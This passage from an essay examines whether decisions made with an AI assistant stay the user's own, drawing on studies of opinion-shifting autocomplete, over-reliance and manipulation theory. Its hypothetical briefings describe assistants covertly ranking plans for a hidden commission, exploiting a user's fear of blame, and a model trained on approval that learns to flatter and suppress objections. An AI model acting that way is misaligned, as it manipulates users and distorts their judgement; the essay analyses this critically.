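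Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or recall the AI's arguments more easily because they have just seen them. Only the last applies directly to people who accepted none of the AI's suggestions, unless the suggestions also affected the sentences they wrote themselves. The experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart.

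The studies also used deliberately biased assistants. In the 2023 study, the model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to restore the bias. An ordinary assistant would adopt the writer's side more easily. Nobody knows yet whether the shift in writers' opinions lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

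Still, these results make approval weaker evidence of authorship. Suppose the director thought the merger was the least bad of four plans, then spent an hour editing a paper that calls it clearly right. She may now think so too, and the paper will match her opinion. This may be an ordinary change of mind, of the kind people often have while writing. But the match can't show whether the paper expressed her opinion or changed it, because it would pass her check either way.

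### Agreeing with the answer but not the reasons

A person can also approve a conclusion for reasons other than those in the text. The director chose the merger because it spares the rehabilitation ward, but the paper justifies it by the money it saves. If the savings turn out smaller than forecast, the paper's argument fails, and the board may return to the plan to close the ward.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how much people care about this difference. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time with one's children. For someone who puts family first, one adviser recommended keeping the time because being present is how you care for children. Another agreed, but because saying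 no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money is how you will care for them in the long run.

People chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time when asked which one they would want to consult. They chose the adviser that matched them on both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. But no adviser was reliably ahead when people were asked which they would use for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates.

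People also became warier as the AI's role grew. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only be consulting one, and in 38% when the adviser would act for them on the same tasks. When it would draft a message to a friend, they turned it down in 27% of cases, even though they could review and edit the draft. Among people with the strongest values, that figure was 41%. The drafting tasks were different, so the comparison is looser, but it suggests many people don't regard editing a draft as equivalent to writing it.

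The study recorded which adviser people said they would choose, but didn't test whether they followed the advice or made better decisions. It also inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person favoured. Park and colleagues cite earlier research that may matter more for the director, which found that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. The board paper's conclusion matches her own, so she is less likely to check its reasons.

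### Approving without checking

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use *cognitive surrender* to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, as when somebody does a sum on a calculator but stays in charge of the reasoning. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. A typical question is "If a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, what does the ball cost?" Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and confidently wrong on others.

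People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer over 80% of the time. Using it also raised their confidence, even when it had misled them.

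On those figures, using the chatbot would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than three times in eight. Surrender can therefore be a good way to get correct answers, and it works better as AI improves. But accuracy doesn't make the answers the person's own, because someone who accepts nearly every answer, right or wrong, adds very little judgment.

A person in charge can decline to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

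| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

People who could ask the AI almost stopped saying that they didn't know, and they were more confident but right less often. In a later experiment the advice appeared unasked, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Following the advice wasn't necessarily foolish, because the participants couldn't have known that the chatbot was so bad at this kind of question, and a person whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to believe it. But the experiments do suggest that people are much less likely to say "I don't know enough yet" when an answer is available. The director,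 who never sent the briefing back, had good reason to consider that response.

People who stop evaluating what AI produces may also come to rely on it more. The software engineering students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) described this happening to them. One got stuck on an AI's mistake, couldn't work it out alone, and turned to a newer model, whose concise explanation solved the problem. These are the students' own accounts, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

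### What makes people check?

Money and feedback help somewhat. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) reports that in the third of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who earned rewards for accuracy and learned after each question whether they had been right were far more likely to override wrong advice, though the faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. The director has plenty at stake but gets little feedback, since she may not learn for a year whether the merger worked.

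*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies of 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The director can check in a few minutes whether the savings in the briefing add up, but checking that no better plan exists would take about as long as preparing the briefing again.

Researchers have also tried *cognitive forcing*, which means designing software so that people have to think before accepting its advice. It might make them answer first, or consider why the advice could be wrong. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, this reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes more modest results from an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Forcing slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly by getting people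 to disregard wrong advice, but it didn't significantly improve their overall performance, and participants liked it least of the designs they tried.

That trade-off is common. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the methods that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much interruption can make them perform worse. Forcing can also fail. In *AI Watchdog*, 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three versions of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Forcing failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Shaw and Nave found that such people were also more prone to surrender, so forcing may work worst for those who need it most. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions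 doctors who tire of alerts.

People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's may still change it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched on 32.7% of trials and otherwise kept their first answer. When it agreed, they switched on 0.3%. Working with the AI also increased their own bias. Recording the first answers made it possible to tell people who followed the AI from people who had agreed with it all along.

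### Proposing first and asking for evidence

Miller argues that forcing people to examine a recommendation is the wrong approach because the recommendation itself takes control of the options away from them and fixes their attention on one answer. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what to do and then explains why. Prudence rarely gives an opinion. She asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you bring up.

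Miller calls software that works like Prudence *evaluative AI*. He bases it on an account in which people faced with something puzzling notice it, think of possible explanations, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle on the best. Evaluative AI leaves the hypotheses to the person and helps with the evidence, whereas ordinary decision support supplies the explanation and leaves the person to judge the software. Evaluative AI can also help narrow a long list of options, but it doesn't have to recommend any of them.

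At the hospital, the director would start by typing that she is thinking of merging the clinics, or of asking the funder for a second year. The assistant would then set out the evidence in the 300 documents for and against each idea. This gives her back the right to add an option, which the four-plan briefing in effect took away. Because the assistant would have to find evidence against the merger, it would also have a reason to look for information like the ambulance service's letter about the flooded road. It could leave that letter out if it were only summarising the case for a merger.

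The arrangement has its own weaknesses, because the assistant still chooses the evidence and the director gets help only with ideas that occur to her. Miller cites research in which experts use intuition to produce a few likely options and then test them. That method suits a director with years of experience better than one in her first month. He recommends the arrangement for rare decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. The director's case meets the other conditions, but her deadline may not leave her enough time.

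Miller's paper argues for a position and doesn't test it in a trial. Its only evidence that people would like such a system is a survey during a talk, in which three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, who had to do the extra thinking, preferred the designs that demanded less of it. Park and colleagues' results come closer to supporting Miller, since participants most often wanted to ask an adviser that argued for the other side from values they held. But they were choosing whom to ask, and reading a challenge to your view of a made-up dilemma takes very little effort.

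The researchers and reviewers cited here say more about how people feel about the extra work than about how long it takes, but it need not take long for the board paper. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Before asking for a draft, the director could write one sentence each on what she has decided, her main reason, how sure she is, and what would change her mind. She could then ask the assistant for the strongest case against the merger before asking for the paper. If the paper called the merger clearly right on grounds of cost, she could see that this did not match what she had written.

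## When does framing or recommending become manipulation?

Even if the director writes down her own view before she opens the briefing, the assistant still has to list the four plans in some order. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call the order, defaults and presentation of options *choice architecture*. In their cafeteria example, more people take fruit when the manager puts it in front of the chocolate cake. A *nudge* is a change of this kind, which predictably alters what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost.

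Thaler and Sunstein argue that the manager cannot avoid influencing her customers, because something has to go in front. Doctors are in the same position. They can describe an operation by how many patients survive or by how many die, and if they give both figures, one has to come first. So the director cannot get a neutral list of plans. Even alphabetical order favours "Close the ward", which comes before the other three. Shuffling the plans would only randomise which one has the advantage.

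Some framing is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every menu equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a crowded subway train where passengers can't help bumping into each other. A man on his way to a job interview deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was inevitable. Likewise, some plan had to come first, so the director can't complain that the assistant put one there, but she can ask why it chose that one.

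The definition of a nudge also protects her less than it seems to. A nudge can't forbid any option, but an assistant that never mentions asking the funder for a second year hasn't forbidden her to ask, so the omission still fits the definition.

### Nudges that learn

Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, uses the term *hypernudge* for a newer kind of choice architecture that adapts to each person, unlike a cafeteria shelf, which looks the same to everybody. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, while Google Maps suggests a turn and, if the driver ignores it, works out a new suggestion from the car's position and the current traffic.

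If the hospital director always skips the staffing tables, the assistant can drop them from her next briefing. Her reactions also go back to the firm that supplies the assistant, which can use them for other purposes. If directors elsewhere approve mergers more readily when the savings come first, the assistant can put the savings first for her too. A single change can reach many people at once. Facebook once altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to test whether the emotions in other people's posts would affect their own.

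Yeung argues from how hypernudges work that they are extremely powerful, but she does not measure their effect. Personalisation does not in itself make an influence bad, since a map that shows a driver's location is more useful to him than one that doesn't. But it can deprive the director of a simple check. She and her deputy can argue about whether the order of a shared briefing makes sense, but if each receives a tailored version, both may find the order natural and never learn that the versions differed.

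### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about which kinds of influence between the two count as manipulation.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This account is appealing because people can weigh an argument or a threat that they can see, but not an influence they don't notice.

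In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, using two cases borrowed from other philosophers. In one, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In the other, a man is competing for promotion with a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her and praises drunkenness, making no secret of what he wants, until she relapses and her work suffers. Someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden can reply that both victims knew what was happening, so either they gave in to bad reasons or the pressure was irresistible and amounted to coercion. That reply preserves the definition, but most people would still call the colleague manipulative.

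Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed a different test in 1996. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals. The ideals that count are the influencer's own, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred. The test has the odd result that the father isn't manipulating his daughter, because he thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty. Some philosophers avoid this by using an objective standard, under which he manipulates her if her guilt is excessive, whatever he thinks.

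The test also has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which often work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle widened his account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including giving in against one's better judgment.

Klenk's test for manipulation concerns why the influencer chose a particular method. On his account, someone manipulates when they influence another person without caring whether the method reveals reasons to that person. Klenk first called this carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made readers think of lazy people, when many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls it indifference. A con man, for example, plans carefully but doesn't care whether his story gives the victim a good reason to pay.

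The indifference test may count too much as manipulation. Someone who dresses up for an interview picks clothes for their effect on the interviewer, even though they are poor evidence of how he will usually look or work. Few people would call that manipulative.

### Five briefings

Suppose that the director might have received any of five briefings.

- **Honest ranking.** The assistant ranks the plans by money saved and says so at the top of the page.
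- **Hidden commission.** The supplier earns a commission from a laboratory company, so it has instructed the assistant to put the laboratory plan first and call it the best overall.
- **Alarming story.** The supplier wants her to reject the recruitment freeze. The page on that plan opens with the true story of a patient who died on an understaffed ward in another city, and no other plan comes with a story.
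- **Fear of blame.** The supplier wants quick decisions. The assistant has found in the director's emails that an inquiry once criticised her for acting too late, so it remarks that the board will ask why she waited.
- **Learned flattery.** Developers trained the assistant to win users' approval. Nobody told it to flatter, but it praises her instinct about the ward and, week by week, raises fewer objections to whatever she favours.

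| Briefing | Hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Breach of the influencer's own standards | Indifference to revealing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking | No | No | No |
| Hidden commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alarming story | Only if she can't easily tell why it is there | Only if the supplier thinks it more frightening than the risk deserves | Only if the supplier chose it for its effect alone |
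| Fear of blame | Yes, unless she knows it came from her emails | Only if the supplier thinks her fear misplaced | Yes |
| Learned flattery | No, because nobody intended it | No, because nobody tried to mislead her | Yes |

The hidden commission counts as manipulation by all three tests, even if the laboratory plan is the best, because the supplier lets her believe that merit determined the order. If a line at the foot of the page disclosed the commission, she could easily find out what was influencing her, and the supplier would no longer be relying on a false belief. The ranking would then probably not be manipulative by the first two tests, but it still would be by Klenk's, because the commission would still determine the order. Klenk's answer seems more convincing if disclosure changes people's choices as little as the warnings did in the autocomplete experiments.

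Reading the alarming story isn't enough to tell whether it is manipulative. Every word is true, but true statements can mislead, as when someone mentions recent crashes to keep a friend from flying. Yet graphic pictures of what smoking does to lungs don't seem manipulative, even to smokers who learn nothing new from them, perhaps because the fear they cause is in proportion to the danger. To judge the story, the director would need to know how it came to be included and what the supplier believed about the risk.

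The appeal to her fear of blame is hard to classify. The board may really blame her for waiting, which gives her some reason to hurry. If the supplier thought her fear was reasonable, the appeal would pass Noggle's test. If the assistant also told her it was mentioning blame because the inquiry still bothers her, the appeal would pass the hidden-influence test too. It would still fail Klenk's test, because the supplier wanted a quick signature and didn't care whether she had good reason to give one.

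### Does anybody have to intend it?

Verdicts on the flattering assistant differ because nobody meant it to flatter. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a system could learn such behaviour. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first to get high predicted ratings. Without constraints, this training rewards any means of winning approval, including a confident tone that makes wrong answers look right.

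Their paper discusses four things that a definition of manipulation might include. An *incentive* exists when a behaviour would earn the system more reward in training. A system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it has a mind. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. *Harm*, on one definition in the paper, means leaving a person worse off overall than they would otherwise have been.

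Carroll and colleagues see problems with including intent in the definition of manipulation and with leaving it out. A definition without intent covers accidents, such as a system that does something covert and harmful once while trying random actions. But if intent is included, somebody has to detect it, and researchers don't agree on how. One promising idea is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. Suppose the director tells the assistant that praise annoys her. If it stops praising her and switches to subtler ways of agreeing that influence her just as much, it seems to be planning. If it keeps praising her, the flattery is more likely to be a habit from training.

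Harm is also hard to judge because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For the director, the alternative could be a less flattering assistant, her old finance team or no help at all, and she might look better or worse off depending on which we compare against.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation. They conclude that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people even when designers don't intend it, and they recommend precautions.

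Even between humans, manipulation may not require a conscious intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two arguments for this view. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne imagines a woman whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. It seems plausible that she is manipulating them, though she has no conscious wish to.

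Later writers have applied similar thinking to machines. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intention can be attributed to an AI system by looking at what its designers, its users or the product itself are meant to achieve, or at its foreseeable effects, much as the law does with negligence. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes focusing on influence that isn't accidental, whether or not anyone intended it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, keep intent as a way to separate deliberate from incidental manipulation. They are warier of covertness, which they treat as a useful proxy that fails in cases such as guilt trips.

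Some of this disagreement goes away if one asks what the answer is for. If the director wants to know whom to blame, it matters what the developers intended or could have foreseen, and by now any developer who trains a system on approval should foresee flattery. Their intentions matter much less if she wants to know how the system affected her decision, because praise that made her overrate the merger distorted her judgment equally whether someone instructed the system to flatter her or it learned to do so.

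Intent, in the sense of planning, also helps predict what will happen after a repair, because a system that plans its influence may find a new route when developers block the old one. But even if a system plans nothing, deleting the compliments may not be enough. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm in such relationships comes from a long series of exchanges in which each reply may be warm and appropriate. They think a colder reply that offers some options could do as much harm as an affectionate one if the user can have either without limit. This is a philosophical argument for a way of governing chatbots, and they haven't tested it on users. It still fits the director's case, in which the objections became rarer although no single briefing contained anything false.

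### Honest framing can still reduce authorship

The honest ranking passed every test. But suppose the director chose the top plan, and would have chosen a different one from an equally honest ranking by the number of patients delayed. No one misled her, but her choice between the two plans depended on a sorting rule she didn't pick, and so less on her own goals.

*Behind the Paper*, a short note by an AI ethics researcher, makes a similar point about rankings and recommendations in general. Because they feel helpful and don't look manipulative, people credit the resulting decisions entirely to themselves. The note offers no data, but the studies of writing assistants and product summaries found much the same.

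Leaving out an option weakens the director's authorship of the decision, but whether it is also manipulation depends on how widely the word is used. According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, manipulation perverts the way a person decides among options without interfering with the options themselves. If he is right, an assistant that never mentions the funder and presents the other plans fairly hasn't manipulated the director. Others use the word more widely. The philosopher Joel Rudinow describes a man who fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer to get into a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realizes he is faking, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. He seems to have manipulated her too, by changing her situation without affecting her judgment.

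Manipulation can also support a decision that is someone's own. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Honest means would have been better, but she still does what she had decided to do. The way her friend influenced her makes this manipulation, but the decision is still hers because it came from her own goals and judgment.

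Any list of plans has an order, but the director can ask for the same four plans sorted by savings, by patients delayed and by units closed. If she would choose the same plan from each list, the order had little to do with her choice. If her choice changes with the order, she still has to decide which of the three matters most to her.

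## Could the AI count as part of the person's own thinking?

A director who writes down her view before opening the assistant's briefing treats the assistant as a separate influence that she has to keep track of. One theory in the philosophy of mind might make that unnecessary, because it could count the assistant as part of her own thinking. Its four plans would then be her ideas, and asking whether she or the assistant decided would be like asking whether she or her memory did.

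### Otto's notebook

The theory comes from *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998). The paper begins with the computer game Tetris, where players have to judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. They can rotate the shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about a third as long. Research had found that players press the button partly to find out whether the shape fits. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the computer does, using the implant would seem to be thinking. The button does the same job from outside the skull, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of the player's thinking too. Their general rule, the parity principle, is that if something in the world plays a role people would readily call thinking if it happened in a head, it is part of the thinking.

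They then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also had his belief before he looked. What Inga wanted and believed explains her walk, and the same explanation works for Otto. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there, although nothing inside his head would have been different before he looked.

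The obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that the differences between him and Inga are shallow. Otto's notebook could be stolen, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga keeps her beliefs even when she is asleep and can't consult them. They suggest that this would be a better way to use the word "belief", not that people already use it this way, so somebody who rejects the suggestion hasn't got any fact about Otto wrong.

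Clark and Chalmers count the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs because of four features. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents are relevant, he can easily get the information, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously endorsed it. They were unsure only whether this last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they thought the internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts" for all but unusually reliant, skilled and trusting users.

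### Does the assistant qualify?

Whether an assistant is a constant enough presence to count as part of someone's thinking depends on the user. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 31% of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. Some of them may rely on it as steadily as Otto relies on his notebook. The director used her assistant for one budget, which is more like a tourist looking something up in a guidebook. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a belief if he used his notebook that way. The director also acted on what she knew about the ward without consulting the assistant.

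Online services can stop working, too. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into generative AI become vulnerable if they lose access to it, for example in a power cut. An occasional outage wouldn't disqualify the assistant, just as Otto's notebook still counts even though he can't read it in the dark. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further condition. Otto can correct a page with a pen, but the director depends on a supplier to repair or update the assistant.

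The assistant is easy to access, because the director only has to type a question. But Otto finds the same address every time he looks in his notebook. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) explains that a language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one of the likelier ones, so the director might get two different lists if she asked for plans twice. She also could not look up the plans that the assistant had dropped.

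Many people would meet the condition of automatic endorsement. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot usually adopted its wrong answers. The director meets it only in part. She rejected the recommendation, but she accepted the definition of the problem as a twelve-month savings exercise without noticing. By this condition, that definition is a better candidate for her own thought than the recommendation is. This makes the condition an awkward defence of her authorship, because the part of the briefing she never examined counts most clearly as hers.

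The assistant's proposals do not meet the past endorsement condition. An instruction she typed last month would meet it, but she had never considered merging the clinics until she read the plan.

Clark and Chalmers say that the word "belief" applies less and less well as these features disappear, and that some cases may have no definite answer. The director's assistant has these features to a much lesser degree than Otto's notebook, though assistants that know their users better could come closer. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning, Clark says that outside information counts if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core", meaning the brain. He expects people to get used to extending their minds this way with more personalised AI.

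It may also matter who starts the process. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a chatbot called Digital Andy that draws on 58 of Clark's publications. They asked whether the publications formed part of the language model's own extended mind, not whether the chatbot extended its users' minds, and concluded that Digital Andy didn't qualify. Otto opens his notebook himself, but a separate program fetched the passages and gave them to the model, which was "merely the passive recipient of information that was collated on its behalf". Smart, the lead author, thought this mattered more than at least one co-author did.

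The same question applies to the director. If she goes to the assistant with her own questions, she resembles Otto. If the hospital's software produces a briefing every Monday, sends it to her for a signature and passes the signed plan to the staff, she is more like the model. Smart asks why the program should count as part of Digital Andy's routines, rather than Digital Andy as part of the program's. In the Monday case, it would be just as reasonable to call the director part of the software's routines.

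### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think theories of the extended mind don't fit generative AI, because those theories assume that only the person generates anything. A notebook or a lump of clay affects what somebody does with it but doesn't propose anything. Generative AI does, and they compare it to clay that has begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

They call the result *midtended cognition*, a term they place between "intended" and "extended". Their first example doesn't involve AI. A speaker calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts the word as their own to express an opinion they already held. Midtention happens when a generative system's contributions become a constituent part of a person's (X's) intentional production of something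 (Z), "whereby X keeps some sense of agency or authorship over Z".

They measure such cases on two scales. Depth is how finely the person's and the AI's contributions are interleaved, from whole documents down through sentences, words and letters to nerve signals. Width is how much context the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written or read. Typing a request and getting back a finished text is shallow, and they class it as conversation, not midtention. That description fits the director's briefing and the first draft of her board paper. So even on an account written specifically for generative AI, the four plans came from outside her own thinking.

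Autocomplete is a better example, because the suggestions arrive while the writer is still forming a sentence. Most writers in the experiments with biased autocomplete denied that it had influenced them, so people can evidently feel that they are the author while a system steers them. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that this feeling doesn't guarantee that the result is a completely authentic product of the person's agency. People may adopt a suggestion because they were about to say the same thing, but also out of "trust, laziness or fear" that their own standards are lower than the AI's.

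In one scenario, a diner hesitates over the wine. A voice in his AI glasses whispers the name of a white that suits both the fish and his tastes, and he orders it. Two other wines on the list would have suited him as well, but the one he heard was a paid promotion. It is hard to say whether he got the wine he really wanted, because he hadn't fully known what he wanted.

A closer fit makes this problem worse. Otto adapts his notebook to himself, whereas the developer adapts the assistant to its user. A system tuned to everything the director has written might feel like part of her, but the developer could also have tuned it to "values and goals different from mine", as Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo put it. She would have no way to know unless somebody trustworthy could inspect it.

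### Endorsing without checking

Margondai and colleagues argue that using a language model well conflicts with the condition of automatic endorsement. Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people ought to check a language model's answers. Research they cite found that models mostly state confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not they are right. A model that is used well is therefore "consulted, not extended". They prefer the concept of *AI extenders*, from earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, which doesn't require automatic endorsement and comes with warnings about dependency, loss of skill and manipulation through the extender.

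Their concern is accuracy, but the conflict is sharper for authorship. Otto can safely skip the check when he reads 53rd Street because he checked the address when he wrote it down. His automatic endorsement is harmless because of his past endorsement, the condition Clark and Chalmers were least sure of. Perhaps a belief doesn't need past endorsement. But when an assistant produces a new plan and the director endorses it automatically, she has never examined it. The more smoothly the assistant fits into her thinking, the fewer chances she has to notice that she disagrees.

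She may also become less able to disagree. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the doctors may not have lost any skill. The wider evidence is also mixed, since classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' problem-solving. But calculators leave users to compose arguments themselves. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI may reduce students' cognitive activity.

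A defender of the extended mind can reply that brains often supply unexamined thoughts. Clark and Chalmers point out that people retrieve memories and produce sentences through processes they aren't conscious of, and that these processes are widely accepted as part of cognition. Dennett's consideration-generator works similarly. The director's conviction that the ward mattered probably came to her in an instant, and she didn't examine it. If she had to examine every thought to be its author, she would be the author of very few of them.

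This reply refutes any demand for constant scrutiny, but it doesn't show that her unexamined hunches and the assistant's unexamined proposals are equivalent. Her experience shaped her hunches but not the assistant's proposals, and when a hunch turns out badly, she may trust the next one less. The difference is partly one of degree, because advertisers and old colleagues have influenced her hunches too.

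Producing new content isn't enough to set the assistant apart from a notebook, because a pocket calculator also returns answers its user has never endorsed, and nobody attributes the sum to the manufacturer. A sum has one right answer, so the manufacturer's aims can't affect it, but a hospital budget has many defensible answers, and the objective used to choose among them affects which one the user gets.

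### An assistant inside the skull

Suppose the supplier had put the assistant on a chip in the director's brain. On Sunday evening four plans occur to her, and she takes them for her own ideas. By the parity principle they are her own, since the chip is like the implant in the third Tetris player. But if the supplier earns a commission from the laboratory company, the laboratory plan still comes to mind first, because moving the search inside her head doesn't change what it was searching for. Clark and Chalmers quote a science fiction novel in which a man connected to a computer system wonders "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?"

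According to *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, the theory concerns when an outside resource can be regarded as part of "an individual's cognitive system". It settles where the thinking happens, but not whose goals govern that system. In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) argues that authorship depends on whether a person's reasons genuinely shape the work as it develops, not on how many of the steps they perform. By that standard, it hardly matters whether the steps happen in the brain, on paper or in a data centre, provided the person's reasons direct them.

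A supplier would also gain little by arguing that its assistant is part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies a similar idea to people who think with AI systems, suggesting that restricting the system may amount to intervening in their cognition. If the assistant were part of the director's mind, the hidden commission would be closer to tampering with her brain than to slanting her post.

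A defender could say that goals extend beyond the person too. Clark and Chalmers propose that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite dishes might hold some of the customer's beliefs, and perhaps even desires. An assistant that kept a record of what the director cares about could do the same for her. But the waiter knows what the customer likes because the customer has ordered it before, whereas the director had never asked for a twelve-month savings exercise and first saw it in the briefing.

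## Can a goal formed with an AI's help still be one's own?

People can make a borrowed goal their own. A girl decides to become a doctor because her aunt was one, and thirty years later nobody doubts that she wants to practice medicine. Perhaps a goal suggested by an AI can become a person's own in the same way. Philosophers treat this as a question of autonomy, or self-government. They have several tests for whether a preference is a person's own, and the tests disagree most when something has shaped the preference without the person noticing.

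The cases of three other hospital directors will help to compare the tests. In January, each thinks that short waits matter most. By December, each thinks that a hospital should balance its books every year, even if patients wait longer. All three used an AI assistant in between.

Priya's assistant argued openly for the change. It told her that hospitals with repeated deficits tend to lose whole departments later. She read the accounts of six such hospitals, called two of their directors, found one of the assistant's claims exaggerated and the others sound, and changed her mind.

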